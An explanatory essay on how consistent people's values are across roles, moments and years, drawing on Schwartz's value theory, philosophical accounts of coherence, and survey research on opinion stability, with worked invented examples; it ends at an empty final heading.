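# How consistent human values are across contexts, and whether people hold a coherent value system

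## What it means for a person's values to be consistent or coherent

Human values are general goals and standards, such as honesty, fairness or achievement, that people treat as worth pursuing in many situations. Psychologists study them mainly with questionnaires, economists look at choices, and philosophers argue over whether one person's values can form a single ordered system. Whether people's values are consistent depends partly on what "consistent" means, since researchers use the word for several properties. It can mean that a person gives a value such as honesty the same weight in every situation, keeps the same priorities across situations, or holds preferences that never contradict one another. A person may meet one of these standards and fail to meet the others.

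Marta, a hypothetical office manager, would say that she values honesty, kindness and fair treatment. At home she tells her six-year-old that a lopsided drawing is lovely. At work she tells a colleague that his report is badly argued. In a shop she buys the cheapest shirt, although she has often said that garment workers deserve better pay. A friend might call her inconsistent, but it would not be obvious what the inconsistency was. Her child and her colleague called for different responses. Buying the shirt conflicts with what she has said about pay, but she may not have thought about garment workers at all when she bought it.

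### Values, attitudes and preferences

*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) lists the features of values on which theorists have gradually converged since the 1950s. Values are beliefs, tied to feelings, about desirable goals, and people use them as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. They also apply across situations. Honesty can matter in business, in sport and among friends, whereas a norm usually concerns a particular action or setting. *Values, Psychology of* (Oyserman, 2015) adds that values are general principles, not a checklist of what to do and when. Two societies can both prize achievement but disagree about what to achieve and when it is proper to pursue it. Likewise, Marta's honesty does not require her to use the same words for drawings and reports.

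Values also differ in importance. Schwartz calls a person's values, ranked by importance, a "system of value priorities" and holds that the ranking guides action, because almost any act serves some values and works against others. Going to church may express tradition and conformity but mean giving up some pleasure and independence. A value system is a person's values, their order of importance, and how they support or conflict with each other. Schwartz pictures these relations as a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting values opposite.

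Attitudes are narrower than values. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe them as likes and dislikes towards anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism. Attitudes can be positive or negative, while values are mostly positive. People often express values through attitudes, but inferring a value from an attitude is risky. Schwartz gives the example of a survey respondent who picks free speech as the country's most important goal. The respondent may be tolerant and intellectually open, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

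Two people who both rate equality "very important" may have different things in mind, and so may one person answering in two settings. Hanel and colleagues report a study in which people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom thought of situations where a value such as equality was relevant. Some thought of treating all their children alike, others of equal pay for women and men, and others of ending racism. It was rare for more than half the participants in a country to mention the same example.

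The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, as when someone prefers X to Y. For example, Marta may like both a cheap shirt and a more expensive one from a firm that pays its workers well. Those are two attitudes, one toward each shirt. If she prefers the cheap one, that is a single preference, because it compares the two.

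Researchers can ask people what they value or watch what they choose. A stated value is one that a person reports when asked. Oyserman notes that people may be unable to judge explicitly what they value, and that they may say what they expect the questioner to approve of. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choice. The simplest rule is that someone who picks X when Y was also available considers X at least as good as Y. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and drop mental states altogether, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him that far. One objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Marta's purchase shows that she preferred the cheap shirt to the more expensive one, but it shows very little about how she ranks fairness if she believed that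 both came from the same factory.

### Five standards

Psychologists use at least three standards of consistency when they compare values across contexts. *One and Not the Same* (Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo, 2012), a study of adolescents in Israel and Germany, describes all three, though under partly different names. Absolute consistency means that a value is equally important in every context. Rank-order consistency means that people keep their places relative to one another on a value across contexts, even if everyone's level changes. Within-person, or ipsative, consistency means that a person ranks their own values in the same order in every context.

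An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Three pupils rate the importance of politeness and independence from 1 to 6 as family members, as pupils and as friends.

| | Politeness: home | Politeness: school | Politeness: friends | Independence: home | Independence: school | Independence: friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
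| Chloe | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ana cares most about politeness in every context and Chloe least, so the pupils' rank order is perfectly consistent. Absolute consistency is missing, because each pupil's politeness rating is two points lower among friends than at home. Their independence ratings stay the same in every context. As a result, every pupil rates politeness above independence at home, rates the two equally at school, and rates independence higher among friends. Between home and friends, all three pupils reverse their priorities but keep their rank in the group on both values.

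The reverse can also happen. Suppose that among friends Ana had given politeness 3 and independence 2, while Ben had kept his home ratings of 5 and 4. Both would still put politeness first, but Ana would have dropped from above Ben to below him.

Researchers usually test absolute consistency by comparing group averages, which hide individual changes that cancel out. If Ana's rating of politeness went from 6 to 4 and Chloe's from 4 to 6, the average would stay at 5 while their rank order reversed. This is how the three kinds of consistency can vary independently, as Daniel and colleagues say they do. But if every pupil rated each value the same in every context, the other two kinds of consistency would follow.

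A correlation coefficient, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores fit a straight line. At 1 they fit a rising line exactly, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 they fit a falling line exactly, so high scores on one go with low scores on the other. The coefficient doesn't depend on the average of either set, so the pupils' politeness ratings at home and among friends correlate at exactly 1 despite the two-point fall.

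Researchers can also calculate a correlation within one person, between that person's rankings of values on two occasions. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* did this for adults' rankings of nine values in 2008 and 2020. For the invented pupils, who have only two values to rank, the correlation between each pupil's rankings at home and among friends is −1. The same ratings thus give perfect agreement between pupils and perfect reversal within each pupil, so a reader who learns only that values "correlate across contexts" cannot tell whether anyone's priorities stayed the same.

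The same divergence appears in studies that follow people's personality traits over years. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* cites a meta-analysis of 92 studies in which average conscientiousness and emotional stability rose through midlife. It also cites other work which found that people's positions relative to one another grow more stable up to late adulthood.

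A person's preferences are formally coherent when they obey rules such as transitivity (if A over B and B over C, then A over C) and do not depend on how the options are described. In *What is (in)coherence?*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip imagines an academic planning a Saturday. He prefers working on an article to volunteering at a shelter, since the article matters and he can write it in his pajamas. He prefers volunteering to watching television, which would seem callous by comparison. And he prefers television to the article, because he is tired and nothing morally obliges him to write. Each comparison draws his attention to a different consideration, so he may not notice that his preferences are circular as long as he compares only two options at a time. Philosophers have long worried that a trader could exploit such preferences to extract money from him, a problem known as the money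 pump.

People can break the rules of consistent preference without being confused about their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who can't taste the difference between any two neighbouring cups is indifferent between them, but still prefers the unsweetened cup to the sweetest. These preferences break transitivity because the drinker's palate is limited. A person's ranking can also have gaps without contradicting itself. For example, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids of Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

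Coherence of this sort also doesn't guarantee good values. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out that people can agree that a set of attitudes clashes without agreeing on which attitude is at fault. If Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will both see the conflict but resolve it in opposite ways. By the same reasoning, a thoroughly cruel person's values can be coherent.

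Kiesewetter and Worsnip treat coherence as the absence of conflict. Fogal and Risberg, in *Coherence and Incoherence*, think this leaves out whether attitudes fit together. Preferences for strawberries over apples, apples over cherries, and strawberries over cherries fit together. Preferences for strawberries over apples, *Star Wars* over *Star Trek*, and conversation with people over conversation with parrots don't conflict, but they don't fit together either, because they are unrelated. Values can also lack conflict without fitting together. A man's ambition and his loyalty to his parents may coexist for decades simply because no occasion has brought them into conflict.

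A person's values are integrated when they are ordered or reconciled so that conflicts among them get settled in a way the person endorses. A doctor might take an extra shift over her child's school play every time, and think every time that she has chosen wrongly. Her values are formally coherent, because her choices are transitive and her priorities are the same in every context, but they are badly integrated. A colleague who settled long ago, with a clear conscience, that family comes first has better integrated values, but may still have intransitive preferences about other things.

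### Context-sensitivity and incoherence

Marta could describe her conduct at home and at work with one rule: be frank with colleagues and gentle with children. If she rated frankness and gentleness in each role on a questionnaire, her answers would probably fail a test of absolute consistency and show her ordering of the two reversed. But the rule doesn't contradict itself, and she can give a single reason for both halves, that a colleague can use criticism and a six-year-old needs encouragement.

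Choices can look inconsistent for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest, Erna, who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. This breaks a common rule that if someone picks an option from a larger set, she should also pick it from a smaller set that still contains it. Her choices no longer look inconsistent once we know that she does not want to take the last piece. The economist Amartya Sen (1993) concludes more generally in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can determine whether a pattern of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

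Sen's point needs a limit, because any two situations differ in some detail, and that difference could be used to excuse any inconsistency. A reasonable limit is that the detail must also matter to the person in other cases. If politeness explains why Erna leaves the last apple, she should accept one when the basket holds two, and she should also leave the last slice of cake. If she takes that slice without hesitation, politeness was probably not the explanation.

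Real incoherence occurs when someone's judgments or preferences differ between cases, but the person can't point to any difference between the cases that they consider relevant. Marta would be incoherent if she thought a colleague deserved frank criticism when a memo called it "feedback" but not when the memo called the same words "fault-finding". She would also be incoherent if she preferred frankness to tact, tact to silence, and silence to frankness, all with the same colleague on the same occasion.

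On Worsnip's deeper test, attitudes are jointly incoherent if anyone who holds them is disposed to give one up on becoming fully aware of holding them all, and if this disposition is part of what it is to have such attitudes. The academic's three preferences about his Saturday fail the test, since they sound absurd when said aloud. Marta's rule about colleagues and children passes easily. The test is awkward to apply to real people. When someone claims to see the clash and keep all the attitudes anyway, Worsnip will often reply that they do not really hold one of them, which makes a counterexample hard to find.

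A person whose values change over time does not necessarily have contradictory values. In *Defining the ways human values are messy*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) distinguishes contradictory values, where a person's firm opinions conflict, from underdefined values, where a person has no strong opinion and the answer depends on how the question is phrased. He admits that there is no clear line between the two. He also calls values changeable. A reader objected that this was only dependence on context, which isn't messy, and Armstrong replied that he meant people changing their values through experience or social pressure. The reader thought that this could also be reasonable, since someone who falls ill from overeating and comes to care more about health has learned something.

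Marta's purchase of the cheap shirt has three possible explanations, and the purchase alone doesn't show which is right. In the shop, she may not have thought about garment workers, and Oyserman notes that even values people endorse influence action only when something makes them salient at the time. Marta may instead have thought about the workers and put the household budget first, which is an ordinary trade-off within a value system. Or she may have believed, even as she paid, that she ought to buy a more expensive shirt. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will, and Worsnip counts it as a milder kind of incoherence because people can evidently do it knowingly.

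## What questionnaires show about values across roles, moments and years

Most research on the consistency of values uses questionnaires based on a theory Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. The theory distinguishes ten values by the motive behind each and arranges them in a circle, so the values in the first and last rows of this table are also next to each other.

| Value | Motive | Group |
|---|---|---|
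| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, change | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change, shading into self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety for oneself and society | Conservation |
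| Conformity | Keeping rules, not upsetting others | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping up family, cultural or religious customs | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Honesty and kindness towards friends and family come under benevolence, and justice for everyone comes under universalism.

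The positions of values in the circle depend on whether acting on one value fits or conflicts with another. *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a child who values self-direction and keeps to an opinion when other children disagree. That act fits well with stimulation but works against conformity. Schwartz therefore expects people to give similar importance to neighbouring values and different importance to opposite ones.

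Across a group, this means that people who rate power higher than average should tend to rate universalism lower than average. Researchers check the pattern with multidimensional scaling, which turns correlations into distances on a map, so that values the same people rate highly end up close together. *Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood* (Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch, 2022) says that hundreds of studies in many cultures have produced the expected circle. In the paper's own sample of 4,615 children from 12 countries, the map matched the theory except that power and achievement had swapped places, as had tradition and benevolence.

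### How researchers score the answers

The Portrait Values Questionnaire consists of short descriptions, or portraits, of people and what matters to them. Respondents rate how much they resemble each person, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One version has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values in a more detailed form of the theory. Researchers average a person's answers for each value, then centre the scores by subtracting the person's average across all the portraits.

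Suppose Lena rates benevolence 5.0 and averages 5.2 over the whole questionnaire, while Tom rates it 4.0 and averages 3.4. Lena's raw score is higher, but her centred score (her rating minus her average) is −0.2 and Tom's is +0.6. Benevolence ranks higher among Tom's values than among Lena's, and the theory is about that ranking. Lena may tend to choose high ratings, and she may also care more than Tom about nearly everything. Centring removes both differences.

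Centring also makes each person's scores add up to zero if every value has the same number of items, so a higher score on one value has to come with lower scores on others. With *k* values that vary equally, the average correlation between two different values must be −1/(*k* − 1), which is −.11 for ten values and −.33 for four. The scoring therefore creates some of the apparent conflict between values. But it doesn't determine which values oppose which, so it cannot explain the circle.

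Centring also doesn't correct for flattering answers. Someone who exaggerates how much they value honesty, because it sounds good, will still have a high centred score for it. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues accept that self-reports can be biased, but cite earlier work by Schwartz that treats the wish to look good as a trait related to people's values. Even if that is right, a questionnaire alone can't show whether a person's ratings describe their priorities or the person they would like to be.

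### Values in different roles

Daniel and colleagues tested rank-order consistency by having adolescents in Israel and Germany rate the same twelve items once for each of several roles. Three items measured each of four values: achievement (capable, ambitious, successful), benevolence (honest, helpful, forgiving), conformity (obedient, polite, self-disciplined) and self-direction (curious, creative, free). For example, a pupil rated "as a student, it is important to me to be creative", and later the same statement "as a family member" and "as an Israeli" or "as a German". Each role had its own page, which made it harder for pupils to compare their answers. The researchers left out pupils who gave all the values the same importance in any one role.

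Among the remaining 2,008 pupils from the majority population, all 24 correlations between roles were positive, ranging from .21 to .60. The average was .42 in Israel and .52 in Germany (.53 when averaging the published German coefficients). If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .42 means that about 64% of pupils are in the same half of the group, upper or lower, on a given value in both roles. A correlation of .52 raises this to about 67%, compared with 50% by chance.

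The lowest correlation, .21, was between benevolence at home and at school among Israeli teenagers. Those who cared more than most about being honest, helpful and forgiving at home were only slightly more likely than others to care more than most about it at school. Among German pupils, the correlation was .43.

Part of this inconsistency is probably measurement error. In a pilot study, 48 adolescents filled in the questionnaire twice, 24 days apart, and their answers for the same value in the same role correlated at only .49. Daniel and colleagues still conclude that roles make a real difference, because pupils rated the roles one after another and could have repeated their earlier answers. But .49 is slightly below the average German correlation between roles, so the pilot gives that conclusion little support. An earlier study they cite gives better support, because a different questionnaire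 produced correlations of .66 to .88 over two weeks.

The three items for each value also correlated only moderately, with an average reliability of .65. When two scales are equally reliable, the standard correction divides their observed correlation by that reliability, which would raise the two averages to roughly .65 and .80. By that estimate, pupils' rank order on each value stays fairly stable from role to role, and the short scales make pupils look less consistent than they are.

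The importance people give to each value does change with their role, though. In earlier work, two of the same researchers found that adolescents rated achievement high and benevolence low as students. As family members, they rated conformity, tradition and benevolence high and self-direction low. Each shift fits the role. The adolescents may care about different things in different places, or they may have reported what a good student or a good daughter is supposed to care about. The word "helpful" may also mean different things in each role, such as washing up at home and sharing notes at school.

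A second study covered 2,016 adolescents from four minority groups and added a fourth role, member of their ethnic group. Correlations between the original three roles were again all positive, from .14 to .63. The table shows how ratings in the ethnic role correlated with ratings of the same value in the other three.

| | Soviet immigrants, Israel | Arab citizens, Israel | Soviet immigrants, Germany | Turkish immigrants, Germany |
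|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | .33 to .46 | .36 to .48 | −.41 to −.25 | −.37 to −.32 |
| Conformity | .38 to .48 | .24 to .39 | −.31 to −.23 | −.34 to −.32 |
| Achievement | .31 to .40 | .25 to .41 | .06 to .12 | .30 to .47 |
| Benevolence | .19 to .48 | .30 to .33 | .06 to .11 | −.06 to .02 |

("Soviet immigrants" are adolescents from families that came from the former Soviet Union.)

In Germany, teenagers who gave conformity unusually high priority when answering as Turkish immigrants tended to give it unusually low priority when answering as students, as Germans and as family members. Self-direction showed the same pattern. The two reversals may be a single effect, because the four value scores were centred, so a lower score for conformity meant a higher score for at least one other value.

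Daniel and colleagues suggest that these adolescents see conforming to their ethnic culture as a way of being independent of German society. This explanation fits school and nationality but is less convincing for the family. The adolescents' parents usually came from the same ethnic culture, yet the correlations between the family and ethnic roles were also clearly negative, from −.34 to −.25. The language of the questionnaire probably isn't the reason, because most Soviet immigrants answered in the majority language in both countries and only those in Germany showed the reversal. The researchers also mention differences in how the two countries integrate minorities, and a larger cultural distance in Germany. They had not predicted the result and call for replication.

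Even if the reversal holds up, it need not be a contradiction. An adolescent may have a rule like Marta's, which is to follow the group's customs within the group and think for yourself elsewhere. Another might give the same ratings because they feel torn between two sets of demands, and we couldn't distinguish the two cases from the questionnaire.

### Values from moment to moment

*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes value traits, which are how important a value is to someone in general, from value states, which are how important it is to them during a particular act. Marta's concern for fairness is a value trait, and the weight she gave fairness while buying the cheap shirt was a value state.

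To measure value states, the researchers had 374 people in Poland, most of them young women, install an app that prompted them seven times a day for a week. Each time, they wrote down what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and said whether they had chosen to do it. They then rated, from 1 to 4, how important each of nine goals had been during the activity. The goals included "help people you care about", "avoid danger" and "be better at something than others are".

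Participants reported 13,873 activities. Skimina and colleagues analysed only the 9,416 freely chosen ones, which came from 369 participants, because they assumed that imposed activities don't reflect a person's true values. This is a reasonable way to find out what people want, but it leaves out the nearly one third of activities that people said others or circumstances had imposed on them. Pressure is most likely to override a person's values in those activities.

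Skimina (2020), in *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*, reports that value states vary more within a person from moment to moment than between people. Personality shows a similar pattern. According to *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, differences between people account for 18 to 33% of the variation in momentary states such as how outgoing someone is, and the remaining 67 to 82% is within persons. These within-person figures also include measurement error.

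Value states vary with what people are doing. Skimina found that personal security mattered most to people when they were travelling in a vehicle, achievement when they were learning, and pleasure during leisure. An activity can also bring a value to mind. People reported more concern for their loved ones during religious practices than at other times, even though people who care more about benevolence in general don't take part in religious practices more often. Skimina suggests that people who go to church out of respect for tradition may then find themselves praying for their families.

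The same data give some support to Schwartz's account of why values form a circle. *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States* reports that the expected pattern of compatible and conflicting values appeared in activities that people had chosen but not in imposed ones. The order of importance among value states also differed substantially from the order among value traits. The paper suggests that value states depend more on the situation than on a person's general ranking. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because a portrait of someone who cares about safety is much more general than asking whether "avoiding danger" mattered during lunch.

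These results make it unlikely that people apply one fixed ranking of goals to every act, but they don't show that people's values change several times a day. Skimina and colleagues describe a value trait as a sensitivity, so that a benevolent person responds more readily than others to a chance to help. A benevolent person who isn't thinking about helping strangers while brushing their teeth still values helping them.

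### Values over the years

Daniel, Bardi and colleagues review long-term studies and conclude that adults mostly keep their general priorities for years, while children's and adolescents' priorities change more readily.

*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* analyzes surveys of 10,860 people, who each answered about three over 11 years. Differences between people accounted for 45% of the variation in hedonism and 59% of the variation in conformity, with the other values in between. The study treats the remaining half or so as change within individuals, but that share also includes any inconsistent answers from people whose values haven't changed, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that adults' values are stable. Individual trends over time explained only a small part of the variation, which suggests that most of the within-person share is fluctuation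 or error rather than steady drift.

Major events can shift adults' values. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues cite studies of immigrants and of people who had lived through a terror attack, but note that such changes may be short-lived. According to *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of experiments, an event activates the values a person associates with it, so someone surveyed right away will probably rate those values higher than usual. A lasting change requires the person to build a new way of seeing things that affects everyday perceptions and behaviour, which is more likely when the event unfolds gradually and repeatedly. A survey taken the week after an attack may therefore mainly capture the temporary effect.

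When people's priorities change, neighboring values on Schwartz's circle tend to rise or fall together, while opposing values tend to move in opposite directions. For example, immigrants who come to care more about self-direction usually come to care less about conformity.

### How well the circle fits one person

The circle was originally found across groups of people, and a pattern across a group need not hold for each member. *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* tests whether the circle holds for individuals, using samples from Britain, the United States and Iran. It fits most people's own ratings, though it fits some less well than others.

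The method, unfolding analysis, places the ten values and all the respondents on one flat map. It puts each person as close as possible to the values they rate highly and as far as possible from those they rate low. This is easy for someone who prizes self-direction and cares little for conformity, because those values are on opposite sides of the map. Achievement and power are neighbours, so someone who cares a great deal about achievement and very little about power is hard to place. A misfit coefficient, *K*, measures how far the distances on the map differ from the person's ratings.

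Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch found that, between ages 6 and 12, children's fit was best at 9 and 10. They had expected it to improve steadily with age. A second study, which surveyed 629 Polish children three times, a year apart, confirmed the pattern. However, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, who used several questionnaires, found the best fit in their adolescent samples, so it is unclear how long any decline after age 10 lasts.

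The researchers mainly asked whether children with a poor fit later change their values more. They combined 13 samples from six countries, with 7,126 children and adolescents aged 5 to 18 at the first survey. The main analyses used the 4,519 with complete answers to the first two surveys and, for longer-term change, 4,034 from studies with at least three surveys. For each child, the researchers calculated *K* at the first survey, then measured the largest later change in any one value and how much the changes differed across all ten values.

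Of 88 correlations between misfit and later change, 80 were positive and statistically significant. The combined correlations were between .29 and .40 when the researchers measured misfit against the circle found in the child's own sample, but only .15 to .20 when they used Schwartz's theoretical circle. Age made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that children may be uncomfortable with conflicting priorities, that conflicting goals may be hard to pursue together, or that children gradually take on the more orderly values of their group. They did not test these explanations.

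Careless answering could produce some of this correlation. A child who ticks boxes at random in the first survey will fit the circle badly and will also seem to have changed by the second, even if their values stayed the same. The correlations were weaker for trends over three or more surveys than for the difference between the first two, as one would expect if noise in single surveys contributed, but they did not disappear, so noise may not be the whole explanation.

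Misfit is also a questionable measure of incoherence. A girl who wants to do well at school and has no wish to control anyone will have a high *K* on the theoretical circle, but her values don't contradict each other. In many of the samples, achievement was closer to conservation values than to power, perhaps because schools reward obedience as well as good results. The same girl might fit well if she were measured against her classmates. A high *K* can therefore mean that a child's priorities conflict, that they differ from other children's, or that the child did not understand the questions.

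## What opinion surveys show about how far people's views hang together

Opinion surveys cover specific issues, such as taxes, schools or foreign aid, to which people have to apply the general values that value questionnaires measure. If values organise these opinions, one of a person's opinions should help predict the others, and the person should give similar answers when interviewed again. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, looked for both patterns in interviews with American voters between 1956 and 1960 and found little of either outside a small, politically attentive minority. Political scientists have argued ever since about whether voters lacked settled opinions or the questions failed to measure them.

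### Constraint between opinions

Converse called the tie between a person's opinions "constraint". In its static form, constraint is how well we can predict one opinion from another, such as someone's view on federal aid to schools from their opposition to expanding Social Security, the American state pension. In its dynamic form, it means that changing one opinion puts pressure on the person to change others.

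Logic accounts for only a little of this constraint. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance at once, but few political opinions are tied together so tightly. Converse thought that a small number of people put packages of opinions together, and that everyone else learns them ready-made, if at all. Learning which positions go together is fairly easy, and much easier than learning why they do.

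In 1956, interviewers asked a national sample to talk about the parties and candidates in their own words. Converse later sorted the respondents by how they explained their judgments.

| Level | How respondents judged parties and candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ideologues | By an abstract yardstick, nearly always liberal versus conservative | 2½% |
| Near-ideologues | Mentioned such a yardstick but hardly used it, or seemed unsure what it meant | 9% |
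| Group interest | By who would gain or lose, such as farmers or workers | 42% |
| Nature of the times | By whether a party had presided over war or prosperity, or by one narrow policy | 24% |
| No issue content | By party loyalty or a candidate's personal qualities, or hardly at all | 22½% |

People who can't explain an ideology may still have well-organised opinions, so Converse also compared answers to specific questions. The average correlation between opinions on different domestic issues was .53 among candidates for Congress in 1958 and .23 among the public. The average correlation between opinions and party preference was .39 for the candidates and .11 for the public.

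Some of this gap may come from differences in the questions. Achen (1975) points out in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* that Converse had to reword them for the candidates. Members of the public said whether they agreed that the government "ought to see to it" that everyone who wants work can find it. Candidates chose between federal programmes, such as public works, and leaving the problem to industry and local government. This more definite choice may have drawn more consistent answers.

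The public's views on school desegregation and on fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing were much more closely tied than its other opinions. They correlated at .57, compared with .31 for the nearest equivalent pair among the candidates. Converse argued that many voters organised their answers to both questions around their feelings about Black Americans, while candidates also thought about the proper role of the federal government.

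### Asking the same people again

Opinions can correlate weakly across a population even if each person's opinions fit together, because each person might combine them in a different but sensible way. Converse reasoned that people with their own systems should at least give stable answers, and he checked this with people interviewed up to three times, about two years apart. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. He guessed from voting records in Congress that the figure for congressmen would be about 18 in 20, but he had no repeated interviews with them.

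People's answers in 1956 predicted their 1960 answers just as accurately as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the correlation should have been weaker over the longer gap. Converse instead proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and the rest answer as if tossing a coin.

Suppose that 1,000 people are asked the same yes-or-no question in three interviews, and that 300 have fixed opinions while 700 answer by tossing a coin. In the second interview, the 300 repeat their first answers, and 350 of the coin-tossers repeat theirs by chance. The 350 people who switch must all be coin-tossers, so their second answers don't predict their third. Of the 650 who don't switch, the 300 with fixed opinions and half of the 350 coin-tossers will give the same answer again in the third interview, which makes 475 people.

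Converse tested the model on a question about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Under the model, the second and third answers should have correlated at .00 among people who had switched sides and at .47 among those who had not. The actual correlations were .004 and .49. The model fit other questions less well, which he attributed to a few people who had really changed their minds. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion about housing and power. Political scientists call the answers given by the rest non-attitudes.

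The close fit is weaker evidence for Converse's explanation than it looks, because another explanation gives the same results for three interviews. Suppose all 1,000 people have a real leaning, half towards yes and half towards no, and each reports it correctly about 77% of the time. Again, about 650 will give the same answer twice, and 475 of them will give it a third time. Half of the 350 who switched will switch back. The two explanations give different results only at a fourth interview, when about 388 people should have given the same answer every time if Converse is right and about 361 if everyone has a leaning. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) cites two analyses of panels with four interviews, and both favoured Converse.

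In either case the totals don't show the switching, just as group averages can miss changes in individual pupils' values. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that in real surveys the distribution of opinion in a country stays very stable while individuals often change their opinions.

### Are the questions to blame?

Achen argued that voters have stable opinions but that vague survey questions measure them poorly. He estimated how much error the vagueness caused and concluded that it explained nearly all the inconsistency Converse had found. On this view, a voter who favours some government help with jobs, but not too much, may agree with a loosely worded statement one year and disagree with it the next without having changed their mind.

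*The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) extended the argument by averaging each person's answers to many questions on one subject. In an invented example, Nora and Ivan answer four questions about government help, from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). Nora's settled position is 5 and Ivan's is 3, but each answer may differ from that position by up to two points.

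| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, first interview | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.75 |
| Nora, second interview | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5.00 |
| Ivan, first interview | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.25 |
| Ivan, second interview | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.50 |

Nora's and Ivan's averages barely move, and Nora's stays well above Ivan's, even though both of them cross the midpoint on every question and so seem to have no opinions. The averages are stable because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out. Psychologists make a similar argument for averaging people's behaviour over many occasions. Real data show a smaller effect in the same direction. When Freeder and colleagues analysed four economic questions that Americans answered in 1972 and 1976, the correlation between the two years was .43 for single questions and .61 for the average of all four.

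But averaging cancels random variation whatever its cause. Nora may have clear opinions and have misread the questions. Or she may have no opinion about any of the four policies, only a faint sympathy for government help that raises her answers slightly. Zaller and Feldman (1992) suggest that people may also hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. Nora's average would be stable in all three cases, so it is evidence of a general leaning, which is closer to a value than to an opinion about, say, health insurance.

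If vague wording were the main problem, it should affect well-informed and badly informed people about equally. Ansolabehere and colleagues found only a modest difference between people with high and low general political knowledge, which seemed to support the vague-wording explanation. Freeder and colleagues thought general political knowledge was the wrong kind to measure, and that knowing "what goes with what" should matter instead. They tested this by checking whether people could correctly place the parties or candidates relative to each other on an issue in both interviews.

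People who knew the political parties' positions held much steadier opinions. In six comparisons from American and British panels, each using an average of four economic questions, the correlation over time was .82 among people who got all four party placements right and .34 among those who got none right. Using more questions hardly raised the second group's correlation. The same person also tended to hold steadier opinions on issues where they knew the parties' positions than on issues where they did not, which a general tendency to answer surveys carelessly can't explain.

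Even people who knew the parties' positions held mostly stable opinions only if they agreed with their own party. Those who disagreed with it had unstable opinions on most issues, with exceptions such as abortion and marijuana. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable opinions on a given issue. They leave open whether people choose a party that shares their opinions or take their opinions from the party. If people commonly take their opinions from the party, much of the stability reflects party loyalty and is weak evidence of their own values.

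Still, the remaining majority don't answer purely at random. When the researchers averaged 25 economic questions from 1992 and 1996, the four-year correlation rose from .22 to .52 among the fifth of respondents with the least political knowledge, and from .49 to .86 among the most knowledgeable fifth. This suggests that even the least knowledgeable have a real, if loose, leaning. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, also argue that political scientists have overstated how unstable and incoherent the public's preferences are.

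A recent figure supports the same conclusion. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), a paper on simulating survey respondents by computer, reports that real people interviewed twice, ten days apart, switched sides in 8.1% of cases. The figure was roughly 35% in Converse's interviews, which were two years apart. People can change their minds in two years, but those who answer at random should switch half the time however short the gap. So either far fewer people answered these questions at random, or many remembered their earlier answers. The 8.1% also excludes anyone who moved to or from the exact midpoint.

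### Unusual opinions or no value system?

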